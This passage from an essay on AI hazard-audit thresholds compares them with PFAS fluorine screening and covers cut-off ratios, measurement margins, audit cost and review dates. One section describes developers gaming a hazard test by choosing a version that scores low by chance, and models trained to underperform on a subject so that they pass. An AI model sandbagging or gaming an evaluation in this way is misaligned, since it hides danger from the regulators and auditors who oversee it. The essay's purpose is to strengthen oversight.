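Under the rule, whether the screen in the example is worth using depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A flagged system has an 8.4% chance of being hazardous, so auditing it makes sense only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A cleared system has a 0.25% chance, so leaving it unaudited makes sense only if a miss is less than 392 times as bad. Between those figures, the regulator should audit only the flagged systems. Above 392, the regulator should audit all 1,000 systems and use the screen only to decide which to audit first.

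The cut-off falls almost in proportion as the harm becomes more severe. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%. To show that a system was below 0.1%, evaluators would need roughly 3,000 comparable cases without a hazard, and no such collection exists for frontier models. For the worst harms, the cut-off can therefore be lower than any probability evaluators can measure, which is the best argument for adding safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

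The formula does not specify how to compare money with lives, and people will disagree about M. Publishing the ratio used to set a cut-off would at least let outsiders see what they are disagreeing about.

### Keeping a threshold sound

A threshold needs a margin for measurement error. Vestergren and colleagues suggest that a fluorine method should have a detection limit below 30% of the legal limit, or 15 ppm for a limit of 50 ppm. They accept a measurement uncertainty of 50%, so a sample that contains 50 ppm could read as low as 25 ppm. A company that wants to be sure of staying under the limit should therefore investigate any reading above 25 ppm.

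AI tests need wider margins because better tools can raise a model's score long after the test. Scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% on one class of software flaw, far more than a margin of a few points would cover. Evaluators have to base the margin on both the test's statistical error and how much users have improved earlier models after release.

Developers and manufacturers also need a way to rebut a false alarm. Suppliers can rebut a positive fluorine test by proving that the fluorine came from something other than PFAS, and Heim and Koessler would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. Companies have no reason to appeal a mistaken clearance, so outside researchers and employees should be able to challenge clearances too.

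Thresholds go out of date even when the test doesn't change. If hazardous systems became ten times as common in the example, 200 of the 1,000 would be hazardous. The same screen, with the same error rates, would then clear 20 hazardous systems along with 640 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared system was hazardous would rise from 0.25% to 3%, but a regulator who checked only the error rates would not see the increase.

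Fixed review dates help if the review covers the right question. The EU regulation requires an evaluation of its PFAS limits by August 2030, but the stated purpose is to avoid overlap with other PFAS laws, not to find out what the fluorine test misses. Reviews that follow a change in the product can catch problems sooner. DAERA advises manufacturers that they may need to update their compliance documents even when they switch to a new paper supplier. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Training an AI system further or giving it a new search tool could invalidate a finding within days.

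#### When developers optimise for the test

A threshold also becomes less useful when developers work towards it, even if none of them cheats. Suppose that a model scoring above 30% on a hazard test needs expensive safeguards. A developer trains 20 equally dangerous versions that would each score 35% on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 points. Each version has about an 11% chance of scoring below 30%. If the errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of the 20 will score below 30%. The developer could then release that version without the safeguards, although it scored lower only by chance and is as dangerous as the others.

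New questions would expose this, because the chosen version would again score about 35% on average. Evaluators should therefore keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and limit how many versions a developer can submit. At WMDP's price per question, a thousand new questions would cost about $55,000, far less than training a frontier model. Evaluators would also have to run some older models on each new set to avoid mistaking a change in the questions' difficulty for a change in the models' danger.

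Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a test. If WMDP's questions had not been public, researchers could not have discovered that the longest answer was often correct. Evaluators could publish questions they no longer use, except those that are themselves hazardous, and let outside experts inspect the unpublished ones in private.

New, secret questions don't reveal a skill if a developer has trained the model to do badly on the whole subject. Evaluators then need a different kind of test, such as training the model further to see whether the skill quickly returns. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's, which would make it harder to prepare for a particular test.

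### Cost and delay

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough auditors. A team that examines 36 systems a year, like the EU's in the earlier calculation, would need six years for the 214 audits in the example. Adding a second automated screen would reduce the number of audits. Suppose it catches 95% of the hazardous systems that reach it, passes 90% of the harmless ones, and makes errors unrelated to the first screen's. About 37 systems would then need a full audit, which would take roughly a year, and the expected number of missed hazardous systems would rise from 2 to 2.9.

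The extra stage avoids about 176 false alarms but adds 0.9 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 196 times as bad as a false alarm. That makes it suitable for moderate harms but not for extreme ones, for which the regulator should pay for more auditors.

Developers may also object that audits would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They also expect credible audits to make customers and investors more confident in AI. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more of this work, but the comparison with other industries is fair.

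The objection about delay is harder to answer because the delay falls mostly on harmless systems, 196 of the 214 in the example. A developer could reduce the disruption by releasing a flagged model to a limited group of users, with extra monitoring, while auditors finish their work. This is reasonable when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it if the audit finds a hazard. A developer who publishes the weights can't take them back, so the audit has to be finished before release.
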